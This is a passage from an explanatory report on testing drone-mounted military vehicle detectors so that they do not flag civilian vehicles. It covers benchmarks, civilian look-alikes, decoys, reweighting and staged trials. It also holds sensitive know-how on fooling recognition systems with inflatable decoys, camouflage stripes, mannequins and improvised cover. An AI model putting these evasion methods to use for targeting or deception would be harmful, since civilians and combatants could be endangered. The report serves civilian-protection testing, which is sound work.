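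The test set had 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with 5,414 labelled people and 5,269 labelled vehicles. The vehicles included Soviet-designed tanks, armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled guns as well as civilian cars and vans. The researchers tested each detector as supplied and again after extra training on VisDrone, a public set of drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs.

The scores were low. With a required overlap of 0.5, the best detector reached a mean average precision of 29.3 percent. On the stricter measure, which averages results over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95, the best score was 15.9 percent overall and 8.1 percent for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial.

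Some of the errors would matter little to a soldier. Labellers had included the gun barrel in a tank's box, but detectors trained on civilian images left it out, so a detector could find the tank and still fail the overlap requirement. The researchers suggest that a lower overlap requirement might have given more relevant results.

For civilian protection, the main limitation is the vehicle labels. The civilian training images had no classes for tanks, so the researchers merged all civilian and military vehicles into one class called "vehicle". If a detector put this label on both a tank and a family's van, both counted as correct. The scores therefore do not measure whether the detectors can distinguish civilian from military vehicles. The researchers acknowledge that an operator would still have to assess the threat from each vehicle, and they did not intend the detectors for operational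 use.

The benchmark also varied several operating conditions at once. All the aerial images came from a site in France with mild weather and some rain, and all the ground images came from a site in Norway. If a detector did worse on the aerial images, the cause could have been the angle, the weather, the landscape or the smaller size of the objects. The researchers say filming from both angles at both sites would have been better.

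The results also show that an overall score can hide large changes. After the extra training on drone images, one of the DETR-based detectors rose from 17.5 to 27.1 percent on images taken from the air and fell from 26.9 to 18.9 percent on images taken from the ground. Its overall score fell only from 27.1 to 26.7 percent. An army choosing a detector for a drone would have missed the improvement if it had looked only at the overall score.

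### What happened when conditions changed

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a US Air Force general's 2021 description of an experimental recognition program that had worked well under ideal conditions. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the program first received data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

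The 90 percent in the article's title was the program's confidence in its own answers, not a success rate measured by testers. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Withholding low-confidence detections would have helped little, because the program gave its wrong answers high confidence scores. Mean average precision would not have revealed the problem either, since it depends only on the order of the scores, not on their values. An evaluator has to check the scores against accuracy on labelled images, separately for each condition.

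Simpson doesn't say how many images the testers used. The testers also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, so the result doesn't show which change made the detector perform worse. The result is still a useful warning, because an army could easily make the same changes by moving a detector from one drone to another.

The published figures for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images, cover several years and use different measures. Its first detectors went to special operations forces in Somalia at the end of 2017. One detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, but more than half of the early detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven.

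In the interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's software "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". US forces gathered more satellite images, had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, and began to find Russian tanks.

The most widely quoted accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times' summary, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The summary does not specify how many images were used or whether the analysts were also tested on images taken in those conditions. Without a comparable figure for analysts, it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the software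 and how much to the quality of the images.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported another test in which AI software alone had a precision of 44 percent, compared with about 85 percent for analysts alone. The software and analysts together did better than either alone. The 44 percent cannot be compared directly with Maven's 60 percent, because precision is a different measure and depends on how common the target objects are in the test data.

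All these figures describe older software, and developers have had years to retrain it. Newer public evidence consists mostly of remarks. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate of recall under battlefield conditions, and it does not cover false alarms.

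Manson also reports that automatic target recognition has not been successful on the autonomous drones the US is developing. The military adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones and trained them on images of Chinese ships. The algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She attributes the disappointing results partly to late software and the difficulty of fitting it to many kinds of drone. A benchmark on a laboratory computer would not have revealed these problems.

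The early Maven figures are a reason to distrust any accuracy figure reported without its test conditions, although they can't be used to predict the road detector's accuracy. Testing Maven only in good weather would have given the army no warning that its accuracy would fall below 30 percent. The road detector isn't intended for use in snow or rain, so the comparable danger is that an officer keeps flying the drone after the weather changes.

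### What benchmarks do well

Recorded images are the cheapest way to test many detectors or many versions of one. Liezenga and colleagues could run more than two dozen versions of their eight designs on the same 3,316 frames without filming the tanks again. An evaluator can also include images from years of flights to cover rare conditions that might not occur during a two-week field trial.

A benchmark is also repeatable because the images stay the same. If an updated road detector flags three civilian lorries that the previous version ignored, the evaluator can look at those images and ask the developer what changed. In a field trial, different light or traffic might explain the result. The manual tells testers to automate tests as far as possible, and a benchmark can run every night during development.

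An evaluator can also use a benchmark to reject a bad detector early. If the road detector flags 30 of the first 300 civilian vehicles, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate on such vehicles is above 7 percent. If the images fit the intended use and the labels are right, the evaluator does not need a field trial to establish that the detector exceeds a limit of 1 percent. The army can send it back to the developer before paying for trucks, drivers and flights.

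Reusing the same vehicles weakens a test, so the evaluator can use the shared test set for nightly comparisons and keep the independent set for the few versions the army might field. When the developer learns which vehicles in the independent set caused errors, the evaluator can move the images of those vehicles to the shared set but has to film replacements.

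## Testing with civilian look-alikes and military decoys

The independent test set contains ordinary traffic, in which few civilian vehicles resemble an army truck. The detector could often misclassify those few and still score well on average. Suppose 50 of the 980 civilian vehicles on the road each day are look-alikes, such as green lorries with canvas covers.

| Civilian vehicles | Number a day | Share flagged | False flags a day |
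|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 50 | 15% | 7.5 |
| Others | 930 | 0.25% | 2.3 |
| All | 980 | 1.0% | 9.8 |

The average false-alarm rate is still 1 percent, but look-alikes account for about three-quarters of the false flags. On any trip, their drivers are 60 times as likely as other civilian drivers to be falsely flagged. Testing without look-alikes would give a false-alarm rate of 0.25 percent.

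Leaving look-alikes out of the sample also makes the test far too easy to pass. In the test of 1,950 vehicles that allows up to 12 false flags, this detector would pass less than 5 percent of the time on ordinary traffic, but more than 99 percent of the time without look-alikes. A tester could leave them out by accident, for instance by filming on Sundays, when few lorries are on the road.

### Why look-alikes and decoys need separate tests

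Testing with civilian look-alikes shows whether the detector flags real civilian objects, while testing with decoys shows whether an enemy can fool it with dummies. Additional Protocol I permits decoys as a ruse of war, and armies use them mainly to waste the other side's effort. According to El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), Russia's inflatable aircraft and tanks are meant to make Ukraine spend time verifying each target and fire precision weapons at dummies.

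If a detector mistakes an inflatable truck in an empty field for a real one, the army may waste a missile. If the decoy is beside a house or a busy road, the strike can also kill people. In November 2026, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* described pickups with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns along roads in occupied Ukraine. A drone that attacked one of these could kill people in a passing car, even if its detector had never mistaken a civilian vehicle for a military one.

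The evaluator should report separate false-alarm rates for civilian look-alikes and military decoys. A detector that ignores every inflatable decoy truck may still flag farmers' trucks, and a combined rate would hide this. The evaluator should also test the alert for people within 100 metres of a flagged truck when that truck is a decoy, because the operator will believe it is real.

### Choosing the look-alikes

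The evaluator starts with the errors already ranked as most harmful, such as flagging buses and ambulances as targets, and looks for civilian vehicles that share a single feature with the army's target trucks.

| Shared feature | Civilian vehicle |
|---|---|
| Size | White box lorry of the same length |
| Outline | Red flatbed lorry with a canvas cover |
| Colour | Green minibus |
| Movement | Four white aid vans driving in a column |
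| Setting | Yellow bakery van parked outside a barracks |
| Heat, if the drone has a thermal camera | Small delivery van with a hot engine |

Testing one feature at a time helps explain the errors. If the detector flags 1 percent of the green minibuses and 12 percent of the red flatbeds, it probably relies more on outline than on colour. The evaluator then combines features, because a combination can cause many more errors than each feature does alone. The detector might flag 2 percent of lorries that are only green and 3 percent of those that only have a canvas cover, but 30 percent of green lorries with canvas covers.

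The evaluator films each look-alike and a real military truck in the same scene, from the same angle and at the same time of day, because otherwise the detector may tell them apart by their surroundings. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this effect on ATRNet-STAR, a large set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. A network that saw only the background, with the vehicle blanked out, still named the right type in 63 percent of images, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

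The background became misleading when Shaya tested networks on kinds of scene missing from their training data. A network given whole images was right 23 percent of the time, while one given only a square around the vehicle was right 31 percent of the time. Background would also undermine an inexpensive test that took its military vehicles from MSTAR and its civilian ones from ATRNet-STAR. MSTAR's vehicles stood in a single grass field, so a classifier could separate the two groups by the ground.

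Pairing each military truck with a civilian look-alike also allows a stricter score, which counts a pair as correct only if the detector flags the truck and not the look-alike. A detector with 90 percent recall and a 15 percent false-alarm rate on look-alikes would get about 77 percent of pairs right if the two results were independent. A detector that flagged everything or nothing would get no pairs right.

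The look-alikes should include vehicles that civilians have altered during war. Drivers may board up broken windows, hang netting over the roof against drones or smear mud on bright paint. A family fleeing with its furniture may cover the load with a tarpaulin that resembles an army cover. Soldiers also alter civilian vehicles. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* relays a report that Russian soldiers were fixing mock machine guns to old vehicles. If a developer then trained a detector to flag old pickups with long objects in the back, the detector might also flag a plumber carrying pipes. Aid workers and residents could supply recent photographs of altered civilian vehicles.

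The evaluator keeps some types of look-alike secret until the last test. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) describes a radar experiment with this design at a US university and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The researchers divided vehicles into targets, "confusers" that the networks learned to reject in training, and confusers that appeared only in the test.

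For the road detector, the developer might train on flatbed and box lorries while the evaluator holds back fire engines, cattle lorries and mobile cranes. The evaluator needs to hold back whole types, not just individual vehicles, because if the developer has trained on 50 cattle lorries, a fifty-first does not show how the detector handles an unfamiliar type.

### Realism for each sensor

A dummy is realistic only in relation to a sensor.

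| Sensor | What it records | How a good visual copy can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Shape, colour and shadow, in adequate light | It never moves and has no tyre tracks behind it |
| Thermal camera | Surface heat, by day or night | The engine is no warmer than the cargo bed |
| Radar | Reflections, especially from metal surfaces and corners | Air-filled fabric reflects very little |

Decoy makers try to imitate heat, radar and radio signals. Magyar Nemzet's *Felfújható csalitankokkal akarja az ukrán vezetés „etetni” az oroszokat* (2023), which relays a report in The Economist, describes how the Czech company Inflatech simulates the heat of a recently fired gun. It adds that dummies must also produce a valid radar signal despite being full of air. El Español reports that some Chinese makers claim to imitate both heat and radio emissions. A buyer would have to test these sales claims.

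Anton Gerashchenko, a Ukrainian government adviser, said that people could not recognise Ukraine's wooden tanks as fakes even from five metres away. This is weak evidence that the tanks would fool a drone 1,500 metres away, because the drone's camera loses the fine detail that would convince a person nearby but may show that the "tank" casts the wrong shadow.

The evaluator can check how realistic a dummy is by filming it beside the real vehicle with the drone's own camera and asking analysts to tell them apart. If they nearly always can, the dummy is too poor to show that the detector can reject good decoys. It can still reveal a weakness, because a detector that mistakes a poor dummy for the real vehicle will probably make the same mistake with a better one.

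The road detector has only a colour camera, so the decoys used to test it need no heat or radar signal. A thermal camera might expose an inflatable truck by its lack of engine heat, but a real truck that has stood overnight is cold too, and a detector that rejected all cold trucks would miss it. Changing the sensor also requires a new list of look-alikes. A green minibus resembles an army truck in colour, which radar doesn't record, while a white lorry on the same chassis as an army truck may look very similar to it on radar.

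### Real vehicles, dummies and synthetic images

| | Cost | Realism | False cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real vehicles | High, because the army has to find or hire them | Highest | The same few clean vehicles appear repeatedly at one test site |
| Physical dummies | Low to moderate | Varies by sensor | Seams, empty cabs, no movement |
| Synthetic images | Low per image once the 3D models exist | Uncertain | Unnaturally clean surfaces or regular noise |

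Real vehicles are the best look-alikes, because the test concerns how the detector treats real civilian traffic. They also have to be different vehicles. Claiming an error rate below 5 percent requires 59 error-free cases, and repainting the same lorry does not create a new case.

In decoy tests, a dummy is the real object rather than a stand-in, so the evaluator should try to get the models the enemy uses. These may be fairly easy to obtain. El Español reports that some replica aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars, and Portal Obronny's *Chińskie dmuchane atrapy na froncie na Ukrainie* describes a Chinese manufacturer that advertises to foreign customers and calls its products combat-proven. Inflatable dummies are also easier to move around a test site than wooden ones. Inflatech's engineer said that an inflatable dummy fits in a backpack and takes ten minutes to inflate, while a wooden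 one needs a vehicle and a team to assemble it.

Synthetic images can show scenes that would be costly or dangerous to stage, such as an ambulance driving through smoke. However, Flynn and colleagues found a large gap between simulated and real radar images. Their network correctly identified 43 percent of real targets when trained only on simulated images, and 86 percent when they added 250 real images to the training data. Averaging 25 networks trained only on simulated images lowered accuracy from 43 to 35 percent, so extra computing did not close the gap.

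Their experiment concerned training, but the gap also matters for testing. A detector could reject every synthetic lorry and still flag real ones. An evaluator can use synthetic images to search for possible weaknesses, then check whether they also occur with real vehicles.

### Reweighting the results

When a test includes extra look-alikes, the evaluator must reweight the results, as for the earlier sample with extra lorries, before using them to predict the overall rate on the road. For example, the evaluator might test the road detector on 600 look-alikes and 400 other civilian vehicles.

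| | Tested | Flagged | Rate in the test | Share of civilian traffic | Contribution to the rate on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 600 | 90 | 15% | 5.1% | 0.77 points |
| Others | 400 | 1 | 0.25% | 94.9% | 0.24 points |
| Total | 1,000 | 91 | 9.1% | 100% | 1.0% |

The detector flagged 9.1 percent of the vehicles in this test, but the army should expect it to flag about 1 percent of those on the road. To get the second figure, the evaluator weights each group by its share of the traffic:

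rate on the road = (look-alike rate × look-alike share) + (other rate × other share)

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, needs a similar correction. If the same test included 100 military trucks and the detector found 90 of them, its precision would be about 50 percent. On the road, with 20 military trucks and 50 look-alikes a day, it would be 65 percent. A confidence score that matched precision in the enriched test would therefore be too low on the road.

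The reweighted rate applies only to the traffic mix used to calculate it. On a road beside a timber yard, where 200 of the 980 civilian vehicles are look-alikes, the same detector would have a false-alarm rate of 3.3 percent, more than three times the limit.

Somebody therefore has to count the look-alikes in ordinary traffic, using a definition that the evaluator wrote before the test. With a definition such as "lorries between six and nine metres long with a fabric cover", two people can count independently and agree. Defining look-alikes as "vehicles that the detector confuses with army trucks" would be circular, because the count would depend on the detector being tested.

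In this example, the best mix of 1,000 vehicles for estimating the overall rate is about 280 look-alikes and 720 others, because the others make up most of the traffic. The evaluator might still use 600 look-alikes to compare several types of lorry.

### What radar studies have shown about unfamiliar objects

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf note that most MSTAR studies leave out SLICY, the dataset's non-vehicle object. A classifier tested only on vehicles from its ten classes never has to reject anything, so its 99 percent accuracy does not show how it would handle an unfamiliar lorry.

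Including SLICY would not have helped much. Engineers made this precisely machined block of plates and corners to check software on a simple, known object, not to imitate a vehicle. In *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, Milligan (2026) trained a network with SLICY as one of seven classes. The network recognised every SLICY image and never gave that label to anything else, whereas 28 percent of its "bulldozer" labels were wrong. Recognising a familiar object is easier than rejecting an unfamiliar one, but the result suggests that SLICY looks too different from a vehicle to be a demanding decoy.

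A minority of MSTAR researchers tested rejection with other objects. *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data* (Ramamoorthy and Casasent, 2004) used four kinds of unfamiliar object and images of background clutter. *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data* (Patnaik and Casasent, 2007) reports similar tests with another classifier.

*Discriminative Models for Robust Image Classification* (Srinivas, 2013) describes earlier experiments in which the unfamiliar objects were a bulldozer and a self-propelled gun. Only the bulldozer is something a civilian might drive. Srinivas's own classifier compares an image with each known class and rejects it if every score falls below a threshold, much like the road detector's "unidentified vehicle" output. The test results for unfamiliar vehicles and empty terrain were reported separately, so good results on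 terrain can't hide poor ones on vehicles.

In a more recent experiment, Flynn and colleagues found that accuracy fell when a system also had to reject unfamiliar vehicles. When they tested only known targets, an average of 25 networks identified 92 percent correctly. When they added unfamiliar vehicles and let the system reject images, overall accuracy fell to 74 percent. A more elaborate way of combining the networks reached 76 percent. In many of the remaining errors, the system labelled an unfamiliar vehicle as one of two known targets.

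The same system scored 0.95 for separating targets from unfamiliar vehicles, which means it would give a randomly chosen target a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar vehicle about 95 percent of the time. This figure is not directly comparable to the 74 percent accuracy because it does not describe performance at the single threshold an army has to choose. The 74 percent also depends on the mix of vehicles in the test. The unfamiliar vehicles came from MSTAR, which has no civilian cars, buses or ambulances, so neither figure predicts how often such a system would flag civilian traffic.

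Shaya found another way that gaps in training data can cause wrong labels. In an experiment with 40 vehicle types, 30 had training images from the test angle and 10 did not. When the nearest training angle for those 10 was 45 degrees away, the network identified only 9 percent of their images correctly and labelled 89.5 percent as one of the other 30 types. When none of the 40 types had training images from the test angle, accuracy was 22 percent, so good data on some vehicles had made the network worse at recognising the others. The effect was small when the gap was 15 degrees.

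This could easily happen to the road detector. If the developer has images of army trucks from every angle but of civilian lorries only from the side, the detector may label a lorry seen from above as an army truck. Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst when its angle is far from the training images of any candidate type. The experiment had no "unidentified" output, and Shaya reports the labels without their confidence scores, so the results don't show whether a confidence threshold would have withheld some of the wrong labels. An evaluator should test the road detector by filming look-alikes from angles missing from the developer's civilian images.

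*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger data set that includes 15 types of truck and 8 types of bus or van, so it is a useful source of civilian vehicles for training. To test whether a detector can tell civilian vehicles from military trucks, an evaluator would still have to image both groups with the same radar in the same places.

### Decoys and camouflage in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use decoys on a large scale. Berliner Zeitung reports that the steel company Metinvest had supplied Ukrainian forces with 250 replica guns and radars by August 2023. In 2024 the head of Ukraine's air force said that Russian missiles had hit dummy aircraft and dummy Patriot air-defence systems.

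His account, if accurate, shows that decoys can attract expensive missiles, but not that they fooled a detector, because Russian analysts may have chosen the targets from satellite or drone images. The account also comes from one side in the war, which has a reason to advertise its successes. UNN notes that no reliable data show whether Russia's roadside mannequins work. Observers have only inferred that the mannequins are meant for drones with image recognition.

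Armies also use camouflage to make detectors miss real vehicles. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reported in June 2026, according to Berliner Zeitung, that Russian forces had painted conspicuous stripes on vehicles to confuse automatic recognition. Geert De Cubber, a Belgian specialist in autonomous systems, said that unfamiliar patterns could impair recognition. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas thought the method might work but said developers could train their systems on the new patterns.

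Neither expert gave a miss rate, and the Ukrainian drone maker who told Military Times that camouflage hides most targets was not talking about stripes. To measure the effect on the road detector, an evaluator could film the same army trucks in the same places, with and without stripes, and compare recall. Any drop would show how much recall the army could lose before the developer retrained the software.

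Retraining a detector to recognise camouflaged vehicles could create a new danger for civilians. If the detector learns that stripes indicate a military vehicle, it may start to flag recovery lorries with hazard markings or vans with striped advertisements. Whenever the developer retrains the detector for a new kind of camouflage, the evaluator should add civilian vehicles with similar markings to the look-alikes.

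A spokesman for Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology programme, said that a person approves every attack. This approval protects civilians near a decoy only if the person has evidence that the detector lacked. An operator who sees the same image of a convincing decoy may make the same mistake as the detector.

### When training on look-alikes goes wrong

Giving the developer images of the look-alikes to reduce a 15 percent false-alarm rate may teach the detector to recognise the specific test objects. If all the inflatable trucks in the training data came from one factory, the detector might learn the pattern of their seams and still flag a wooden dummy. Similarly, if the evaluator hired ten lorries, the detector might learn to recognise only those ten.

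Testing with look-alike types kept secret from the developer shows whether retraining has improved the detector's performance on unfamiliar vehicles. Suppose the retrained detector flags as military 3 percent of the look-alike types it saw in training but 14 percent of the secret ones. Its performance on unfamiliar vehicles has barely improved, and drivers of vehicle types missing from the training data are still at risk. The test of the next version needs new secret types.

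Training against look-alikes can also make the detector miss more military trucks. Suppose the false-alarm rate falls from 15 to 3 percent for all look-alikes and stays at 0.25 percent for other civilian vehicles, while recall for military trucks falls from 90 to 80 percent. The detector would wrongly flag about 4 civilian vehicles a day instead of 10, but miss 4 military trucks instead of 2.

The army could have done slightly better without retraining. Raising the original detector's threshold from 0.6 to 0.75 also reduced recall to 80 percent and left about 3 false flags a day. Retraining may have moved some risk from drivers of look-alikes to other drivers, but it did not reduce the total. The evaluator should therefore compare the old and new versions at the same recall, both for all civilian vehicles and for look-alikes alone.

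The extra missed trucks will probably be the ones that most resemble civilian lorries. If half of the army's target trucks have canvas covers, recall could fall from 90 to 70 percent for covered trucks and stay at 90 percent for the rest. An enemy who noticed could cover all its trucks, which would lower overall recall to 70 percent. Reporting recall separately for covered trucks would let the army see this risk before it accepted the retrained version.

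## Staged field trials and simulation

Recorded images show how the detector labels vehicles, but not whether the drone, its radio link and the analyst's screen keep up with a moving scene. To test that, the army needs a staged trial, in which it flies the real drone over a road on a military range, without releasing any weapons, while role-players act out planned scenes with hired vehicles.

### Setting up the trial

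The evaluator starts from the requirements and writes at least one scene for each.

| Requirement | Scene | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Few false flags on civilian vehicles | A green lorry with a canvas cover drives past and parks behind a military truck | The analyst sees a truck flag on the lorry |
| Emblem alert | An ambulance turns a corner, which brings its red cross into view | The analyst sees a truck flag, or no emblem alert |
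| Alert for people near a flagged truck | Someone walks out from behind a shed 60 metres from a military truck | No alert within two seconds |
| Finding military trucks | A military truck drives in a line of civilian traffic | No flag |

The evaluator then hires the vehicles and recruits the role-players. The lorries should come from many owners and keep their usual dirt, dents and loads. Role-players behave more naturally if they have an errand instead of a route. Someone who has to change a tyre, for example, will kneel, fetch tools and walk round the vehicle instead of just walking in a straight line.

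In a staged trial, every vehicle and person carries a satellite tracker so that the evaluator knows where each one was. The trackers' clocks need to match the drone's. If they differ by two seconds, a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour will appear 33 metres from its true position, and in a convoy the evaluator could match the system's detection of the lorry to the wrong vehicle.

The evaluator randomises the order of the vehicles, the stretch of road and the time of day. This keeps the detector from telling vehicles apart by their shadows or surroundings, as it might in a poorly built benchmark. Full randomisation is often impractical. Moving everyone to another stretch of road might take an hour, so the evaluator could pick the road at random once per half-day and the vehicle before every pass. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems advises planners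 to allow for such limits when they design a test.

Neither the analysts nor the developer should see the schedule. An analyst who knows an ambulance is due at ten o'clock will look for one. The developer hands over a final version of the software before the evaluator draws the lots, and drivers get their instructions by radio just before each pass.

During the trial, the evaluator logs every flag and the time it reached the analyst's screen. The log should also include every flag the detector withheld, with its score, so the evaluator can count how many civilian lorries and how many military trucks the detector left as "unidentified vehicles". If the evaluator also saves the raw video, the whole trial can be rerun later at a different threshold.

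A safety officer needs written rules for when to halt a pass, which might include a member of the public entering the range, a vehicle leaving its route or the drone losing its radio link. The evaluator decides beforehand which halted passes to repeat and reports every halted pass, so that nobody can discard a bad result by calling it a safety stop.

Experts should also look for hazards in the test plan itself. The guidebook describes a team that did this before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety reviews, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some of the procedures for handing control between the human and the software had been ambiguous.

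### How much a few dozen passes can show

Suppose 40 different look-alike lorries each drive past once and the detector flags none of them. The upper bound on its false-alarm rate for such lorries is then about 7 percent. This result is good evidence that the developer has lowered the rate from the earlier 15 percent, because a detector with that rate would complete all 40 passes without a false alarm less than once in 600 such trials. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take 299 different lorries with no false alarms.

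A test of only 10 passes would miss the same 15 percent fault about one time in five (0.85^10 ≈ 0.20). Ten passes can be completed in a morning, so an army in a hurry could easily stop there and conclude that the fault was gone.

Hiring fewer lorries and sending each past several times saves money but weakens the evidence. The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.5 between passes by the same lorry.

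| Lorries | Passes by each | Approximate independent cases | Upper bound if there are no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7% |
| 20 | 2 | 27 | 11% |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 34% |

A staged trial is a poor way to prove a low error rate. Its main use is to check whether the detector performs in the field as it did on recorded images, and to look for faults that recorded images could not reveal.

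### What a live scene adds and distorts

A field trial can reveal delays that a laboratory benchmark misses, because the laboratory computer reads its images from a disk and the test doesn't include the drone's radio link or the analyst's display. For example, if the drone's onboard computer takes 0.4 seconds to process an image, the radio link adds 1.2 seconds and the display adds 0.6, the alert for a person near a truck arrives after 2.2 seconds. The system then fails the two-second requirement, even if the detector found every person in the benchmark.

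Movement causes other faults. Lorries raise dust, pass behind trees and change shape in the image as they turn. The drone shakes in the wind, and its camera may take a second to refocus when the operator zooms. A detector may correctly ignore a lorry for nine seconds, then flag it in the tenth as it turns side-on.

People also react to the drone. A driver who hears it may brake or pull over under a tree, and someone on foot may run for a ditch. Either reaction could look suspicious to an analyst, and neither appears in footage taken from too far away for people to notice the drone.

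Scenes on a military range tend to be tidier than those in a war zone, with working vehicles, clear verges and no rubble. The evaluator can add wrecks, market stalls and washing lines, though this takes time and money. The developer may also have trained the detector on footage from the same range, so the evaluator should use a stretch of road that does not appear in that footage.

Role-players are harder to make realistic. They know that nobody will attack them, so they don't panic, crowd into a single pickup or go back for a relative. People who have lived or worked in a war zone could tell the evaluator what civilians there carry, how they travel and what they do when they hear a drone. Some people, such as small children and the badly injured, should not take part, so the evaluator would have to represent them with dummies or simulated figures.

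Staged trials also have too few civilian vehicles. A trial with 40 military trucks would need 1,960 civilian vehicles to reproduce the road's usual traffic, but it might have only 80. This mix inflates precision and will get the analysts used to seeing a military truck every few minutes.

### Letting an opposing team improvise

After the scripted scenes, the evaluator has a separate team try to make the detector fail using methods the team chooses. The team needs goals that involve civilians, in addition to the usual military goal of hiding a truck. It could score a point whenever the detector flags a civilian vehicle as military or gives no alert for a person beside a truck. It should use only things that soldiers or civilians would have at hand, such as tarpaulins, mud, branches and farm equipment.

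The scripted scenes come first because they measure error rates under planned conditions. The opposing team looks for the worst cases, so its results can't be averaged with those from the scripted scenes. If the team finds that a ladder on the roof causes the system to classify a white van as military, the evaluator can script a new scene in which 40 vans with ladders drive past the drone, and measure how often the error occurs.

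In *Four Battlegrounds*, the former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre recounts a field test of a device for detecting people. The device came from the Squad X programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023). Business Insider reports that the DARPA team spent six days training it with a group of marines. Eight marines then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected.

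Marines easily approached a DARPA robot undetected, according to WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023). Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling all the way, and another carried branches from a fir tree. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* points out that the software had been trained to detect people walking.

These articles all retell Scharre's account, which relies on a source whom the excerpt in HotHardware calls only "Phil", so they don't count as separate confirmations. A test with eight marines and a handful of tricks is also too small to give an error rate. But one undetected approach is enough to show that a weakness exists, and more scripted tests would not have found this one. If the device had detected 1,000 walking marines in a row, the evaluator could have claimed a miss rate below 0.3 percent for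 people walking, but would not have learned whether the device could detect people in boxes.

The marines were trying to deceive the device, but civilians may evade a detector by accident. A woman carrying a mattress on her head, a man pushing a loaded handcart and a child crawling under a fence don't look much like people walking. If the road detector's alert left them out, an analyst might approve a strike on the truck beside them. The opposing team should include someone whose job is to think of ordinary things civilians do that the detector might miss.

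Free play also has limitations. The guidebook warns that assumptions about an adversary's behavior may not match real threats. Soldiers who have trained together may also keep trying the tricks they know, so the evaluator should change the team between trials.

### Filling the gaps with simulation

A simulation can cover scenes that testers cannot stage in the field, such as low winter sun during a July trial. To do so, it must model the road, the vehicles and the drone's camera, and feed the resulting images to the same detector software that the drone carries.

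Simulation can also cover many combinations. With 12 positions of the sun, 10 distances, 12 viewing angles and 5 levels of dust, there are 7,200 ways to show one lorry. For 20 models of lorry, that makes 144,000 images. A detector that processes 30 images a second would get through them in 80 minutes. The evaluator could then look for patterns, such as the detector wrongly flagging a lorry whenever it has a canvas cover and faces the drone in low sun.

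The 144,000 images still show only 20 models of lorry. They can give a very precise error rate for the simulation, but, as with other synthetic images, that rate may be wrong for lorries on real roads.

Simulated people need to behave realistically as well as look realistic. *Human Data Collection for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Aid Development* (Mezzacappa, 2020) describes a US Army laboratory's method for this. Researchers use motion capture and video to record people playing the enemy, then turn the recordings into figures in a virtual scene. An evaluator could do the same with the role-players on the range, but because the role-players are calm, the figures would also behave calmly.

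A test can also combine real and simulated parts, which the military calls live, virtual and constructive testing. "Live" means real people using real equipment, "virtual" means real people using simulated equipment, and "constructive" means that the people are simulated too. For the road detector, the army could fly the real drone over an empty road while a computer inserts a simulated bus into its video. The test would then include real delays and camera shake without putting a bus full of people on a test range. The inserted bus would have to move, cast shadows and blur exactly as a real one does, which is difficult.

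### Checking the simulation against live results

The evaluator can check the simulation by recreating passes from the staged trial. The trackers and the schedule supply the position, direction and time of each pass, so the simulation can show the same type of lorry in the same place with the sun in the same position.

Suppose the detector flags 6 of 40 look-alike lorries in the simulation, or 15 percent. If the true rate on the range were also 15 percent, the live trial would produce between 2 and 10 false flags about 96 percent of the time. A live result of 12 or more would happen by chance only about once in 100 trials, so the evaluator should suspect that the simulation is too easy.

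If the live trial also gives 6 false flags, this is weaker support for the simulation than it seems. A result of 6 in 40 is compatible with true rates from about 6 to 30 percent. The detector may also have flagged different lorries in the two tests. If only one lorry was flagged in both, that is about the overlap expected by chance. The simulation would then have given the right total without reproducing what makes a lorry look military to the detector. The guidebook recommends comparing the spread of the results as well as the average, and an evaluator can also compare the detector's scores lorry by lorry.

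According to the guidebook, when many cheap tests disagree with a few accurate ones, the cause is usually a flaw in the models or assumptions behind the cheap tests. The testers should fix the flaw and rerun the cheap tests. Before they do, the evaluator should check the trackers and labels, because the live result could be wrong. The testers then need new live passes to check the repaired simulation, because programmers who adjust the dust and shadows until it matches the first 40 passes have shown only that they can match those passes.

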